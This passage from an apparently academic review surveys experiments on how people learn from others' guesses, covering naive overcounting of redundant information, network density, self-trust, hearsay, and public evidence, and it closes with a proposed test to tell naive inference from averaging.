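Repeated guessing tests several abilities at once, because people must keep track of who has heard what over many rounds. A queue, in which people act one after another, is simpler. In *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*, Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018) asked each participant to estimate the sum of their own signal and the signals of everyone before them. Each participant saw all the earlier estimates.

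When people moved one at a time, the right answer was easy to find because each person only had to add their own signal to the latest estimate, as in Eyster and Rabin's queue. About 75% of participants did this. The others overcounted earlier signals, which made the group imitate too much, but this did only mild harm.

In a second version, four people moved at a time and saw the estimates of all earlier groups. Let E₁ be the sum of the first group's four estimates and E₂ the sum of the second group's. Each member of the second group should have added E₁ to their own signal, so E₂ contains the first group's signals four times and the second group's once. Someone in the third group who wants to count each signal once needs

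E₂ − 3 × E₁ + own signal.

If the first group's estimates add up to 3 and the second group's to 14, the two groups' signals add up to 5, but a naive person would add the two totals and get 17. The correct formula for someone in the fourth group is E₃ − 3 × E₂ + 9 × E₁, plus their own signal. Exact reasoners therefore have to anti-imitate, with weights that alternate in sign and grow with each group further back.

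Eyster and colleagues found that participants acted against some earlier estimates in 16% of cases overall, and in 35% of the cases where the need to do so was plainest. The 35% was more than the researchers had expected, but still far too low. Late estimates were much too extreme, and on average participants would have earned substantially more by ignoring everyone before them. If everyone were fully naive, each group's signals would count five times as much as the next group's, and the fourth group would count the first group's signals 25 times.

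The results of the two versions suggest that people's reasoning depends on how hard it is to correct for redundancy. In the single-file version, a person who trusts the most recent estimate gets the right answer without understanding why the earlier ones are redundant. No equally simple habit works when four people move at a time.

### Seeing more people and learning less

Experiments can test what naive inference implies for a whole group, rather than whether individuals reason naively. Dasaratha and He had proved that naive people who act in turn do worse in denser networks. In their experiment, participants guessed which of two states was true, using their own signal and the guesses of some of the people before them. Participants knew that they had a 25% chance of seeing each predecessor's guess in the sparse networks and a 75% chance in the dense ones. There were 130 networks of each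 kind, with 40 people in each.

Before collecting any data, Dasaratha and He announced that their main measure would be how often the last eight people guessed correctly. On average, the 33rd person saw eight earlier guesses in a sparse network and 24 in a dense one. Yet the last eight people in the sparse networks were right 12.6% more often than people who saw no earlier guesses, compared with 5.7% more often in the dense networks. If density made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 2.4% of the time.

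Neither exact reasoning nor averaging predicts this pattern for people in the same positions. The pattern would also arise if some people were naive and the rest ignored everyone else, so the experiment does not show that everyone is naive.

Across all 40 positions, network density made no significant difference to accuracy, because people near the front of the queue did better in the dense networks. Naive inference also predicts this early advantage, since people near the front see little redundant information to overcount, and each extra guess they observe is mostly new evidence.

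### Trusting oneself too much

Naive people give others too much credit, but many experiments find that participants give them too little. Georg Weizsäcker's *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (2010) pooled the results of earlier queue experiments and found that participants followed their own signal more often than would have earned them the most, given how the people before them had actually behaved. According to *Learning Through Imitation*, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel repeated the analysis in 2013 with more data and a modified method, and found a smaller bias. De Filippis and colleagues found in 2022 that people overweight their own signal only when it conflicts with what others have done.

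Eyster and Rabin reply that the relative weights on early and late signals matter more in the long run. To see why, suppose that everyone in a queue sees all earlier actions, that actions reveal log-odds, and that each naive person counts their own signal twice before adding up the others' actions. Everybody's log-odds are then exactly twice what they would be in an ordinary naive queue, so the relative weights do not change. Half of the weight still falls on the first signal, and a late person's view is still only as informative as three signals.

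Discounting other people's actions helps more. If each person adds half of the others' log-odds, as in the networks with weaker links, a late person's view is worth five signals, however long the queue becomes. People can therefore listen too little to others and still count the same evidence too often, so Weizsäcker's finding does not refute the claim that people are naive about redundancy.

### Telling evidence from hearsay

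If two colleagues both recommend a coffee shop, their agreement is weaker evidence if one of them has only heard about it from the other. *Naïve information aggregation in human social learning* (Fränken, Valentin and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to introduce three experiments in which participants had to allow for this kind of dependence between other people's judgements. In the task, participants had landed on one of two planets. Two-thirds of the fish were blue on Planet Blue, and two-thirds were red on Planet Red. Each participant tried to work out which planet they were on from the occasional fish they caught and the judgements of two other players. They answered ten times, on a seven-point scale from confident blue to confident red.

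In the first experiment, 146 people each played the part of A, alongside two computer players, B and C. B and C made the same judgements for everybody, and only the information about who could see whom varied. Without that information, blue was the better answer, and 80% chose it. If C had seen B's judgements and still disagreed, C must have had strong evidence of their own, which made Planet Red more likely. Only 34% of the people who knew that C had seen B chose red. On average, though, their judgements did move towards red, so some of them used the information. A naive model gave the best prediction for 48% of participants, and a model that corrected for shared evidence was best for 24%.

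The second experiment used 42 groups of three real people. A caught a red fish, then B caught a blue one, and much later C caught a red one. In half of the groups, C could see B's judgements, and everyone knew it. C would lean towards blue at first because of B, then return to neutral after catching the red fish. A naive A assumes that a neutral C has no evidence, and so counts one red fish and one blue. A careful A realises that C has moved from blue to neutral and must have caught a red fish, and so counts two red and one blue. The naive model best predicted 13 of the 21 A players in these groups (62%), and the structure-sensitive model best predicted two (10%).

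The difference was smaller in the third experiment, where nobody knew who saw whom. In the groups where C did see B, each model was best for 29% of the A players. Fränken and colleagues also calculated what a careful reasoner would have concluded from the real players' judgements. In these groups the reasoner would have leaned slightly towards the wrong planet, because it would have corrected for redundancy on the false assumption that B and C were careful reasoners too. The real A players leaned the right way on average, although just under half of them chose the right planet.

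The samples are small, and Fränken and colleagues did not register their predictions in advance. The best-fitting models include a tendency to repeat one's last answer, which the researchers added after collecting the data. They did not test an averaging model, so some of the people they call naive may have been averaging.

### When everyone can see the evidence

In theory, imitation makes the least sense when nobody has any private evidence. The urn game in *Learning Through Imitation*, described earlier, includes this case. Its 606 participants each received a new draw after every guess. The table lists the six versions of the game and how often exact reasoners would be right in the last round.

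| What participants saw | Group size | Participants | Exact reasoners right in round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only their own draws | 1 | 80 | 81% |
| Their own draws and others' guesses | 8 | 136 | 90% |
| Their own draws and others' guesses | 4 | 76 | 86% |
| Everyone's draws | 8 | 82 | over 99% |
| Everyone's draws and guesses | 8 | 152 | over 99% |
| Everyone's draws and guesses | 4 | 80 | 96% |

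In groups of eight where everyone saw all the draws, people who also saw one another's guesses were right 5.1 percentage points more often. The standard error is 2.8 points, so the gain falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The groups that saw only draws played online, while half of the sessions where people also saw guesses took place in a laboratory. The experimenters found no difference between the online and laboratory sessions where people saw guesses. Seeing guesses had a clearer effect on agreement, increasing the size of a group's majority by 9.5 percentage points.

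Seeing other people's guesses helped because participants made mistakes in counting, especially when the draws were nearly even. In those cases, participants who saw only draws picked the colour that had come up more often 73% of the time, compared with 79% for those who also saw guesses. If seven other people each counted correctly 73% of the time and made their mistakes independently, their majority would be right about 91% of the time, so participants could have gained more by copying it.

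The experimenters divided participants by their scores on six reasoning questions. High scorers read the draws better, but both groups copied others mainly when the draws were close. In each group, the people who copied more in those cases were right more often. Among low scorers, those who responded more strongly to others' guesses were right 86% of the time, compared with 70% for the rest. Among high scorers, the figures were 91% and 81%. The people who responded more strongly may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

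These results were reproduced by a simple model in which each person keeps a rough tally of the draws and looks at the last guess of one other person, picked at random. Both influence which colour the person chooses, with some randomness, and the same surplus of one colour counts for less when there have been more draws in total. Suppose that after ten rounds there have been 80 draws, with four more red than green. With the estimates for groups that saw both draws and guesses, a person chooses red about 73% of the time after seeing a red guess and 42% of the time after seeing a green one. With a surplus of twenty, the figures are 91% and 73%. An exact reasoner would choose red in all four cases.

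Participants who saw others' guesses but not their draws were right 7.6 percentage points more often than people who played alone, and by the thirteenth round they were doing better than the solo players did in the twentieth. Seeing everyone's draws instead of their guesses raised accuracy by another 7.8 points.

Larger groups did clearly better only when the draws were public. People who saw all draws and guesses were right 6.5 percentage points more often in groups of eight than in groups of four, but for those who saw only guesses the difference was 0.8 points, with a standard error of 2.2. This resembles the limit that Harel and colleagues proved for the speed of learning from actions, but their limit concerns the long run and the experiment lasted only twenty rounds. From the third round on, exact reasoners in groups of eight would have been right four to six points more often than those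 in groups of four, and the experiment cannot quite rule out a gap of that size. The fitted model suggests instead that larger groups helped little because people look at only one other guess at a time.

Imitation may also need a large enough group to be useful. In a 2020 experiment by Evdokimov and Garfagnini, people in pairs received new signals every round, and seeing the other person's guesses did not significantly affect how well they did.

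### How hard others tried

Another person's judgement is more informative if that person had a reason to be careful. Dasaratha and He (2026), in *Attention and Social Learning*, asked whether people take this into account. In their experiment, 600 people repeatedly looked at a grid of 225 orange and purple balls and said which colour was more common. The split was always 115 to 110, so careful counting would always give the right answer. The half of participants who earned $1.25 for each correct answer were right 69% of the time, while the half who earned 5 cents were right 63% of the time.

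A second group of 393 people then estimated how accurate the first group had been. They first guessed the accuracy of people with the same pay as themselves, giving 60% for the well-paid and 57% for the badly paid, so they underrated both. Each later estimated the accuracy of people on the other rate of pay. Only 55% thought the better-paid people were more accurate, while 19% thought there was no difference and 25% thought the badly paid were more accurate.

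The second group also saw pairs of answers to the same question, one from each pay level, and estimated how likely each colour was. When the answers conflict, the better-paid person is right about 57% of the time. Participants leaned towards that person's answer in 42% of these cases, and only 22% of participants did so both times they faced a conflict. Their average estimates nevertheless match what Bayes' rule gives for someone who believes the two pay levels lead to accuracies of 56% and 62%. On average, then, people combined the two answers reasonably well but underestimated others' accuracy, and their beliefs varied widely. Dasaratha and He note that they cannot separate wrong beliefs from a wrong way of combining the answers.

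In another task, people studied the grid knowing that they would see an earlier participant's answer before giving their final one. They had more reason to study it carefully if that participant had earned only 5 cents. But they spent about 26 seconds on it in that case, and 32 seconds if the participant had earned $1.25. Those who expected to see a well-paid participant's answer had practised for high pay themselves, so they may have spent longer out of habit. Still, there was no sign that people check unreliable sources more carefully than reliable ones.

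### Which rule fits which setting

People come closest to exact inference in the single-file queue, where three-quarters of them found the right rule, which takes only one addition. Naive inference fits better when several people act in each turn, or when each person sees only part of the queue, and the density experiment favours it over both exact inference and averaging. When people in a network guess repeatedly, following the local majority describes Indian villagers well and perhaps half of Mexican students. When the evidence is public, people combine their own imperfect count with a look at someone else's guess.

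The repeated experiments provide little evidence on whether people average or infer naively. With two options and equally accurate signals, people follow the majority in their neighbourhood under both rules, so the villagers may have been using either. The rules differ in how confident people become, so to tell them apart an experimenter would have to ask people for their beliefs, and would also have to distinguish those who average from those who simply distrust others.

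Experimenters can show a participant who has no signal three people who each report a 70% belief in state 1. In one version, each of the three has their own signal. In a second version, only one has a signal, and the other two repeat that person's report. The participant knows which version applies.

| How the participant reasons | Three separate signals | One signal, repeated twice |
|---|---|---|
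| Exactly | 92.7% | 70% |
| Naively | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| By averaging the three reports with their own 50% | 65% | 65% |
| Exactly, but treating a 70% report as worth only 60% | 77% | 60% |

Both answers are needed because a low answer to the first version could come from averaging or from distrust, and only the drop from one version to the other tells them apart. Repeating the test with computer players that follow a stated rule would show how much of the distrust comes from doubts about other people's competence. Having more people report would widen the gap between averaging and naive inference. With six people who each have their own signal, a naive participant would be 99.4% sure and an averager 67%.
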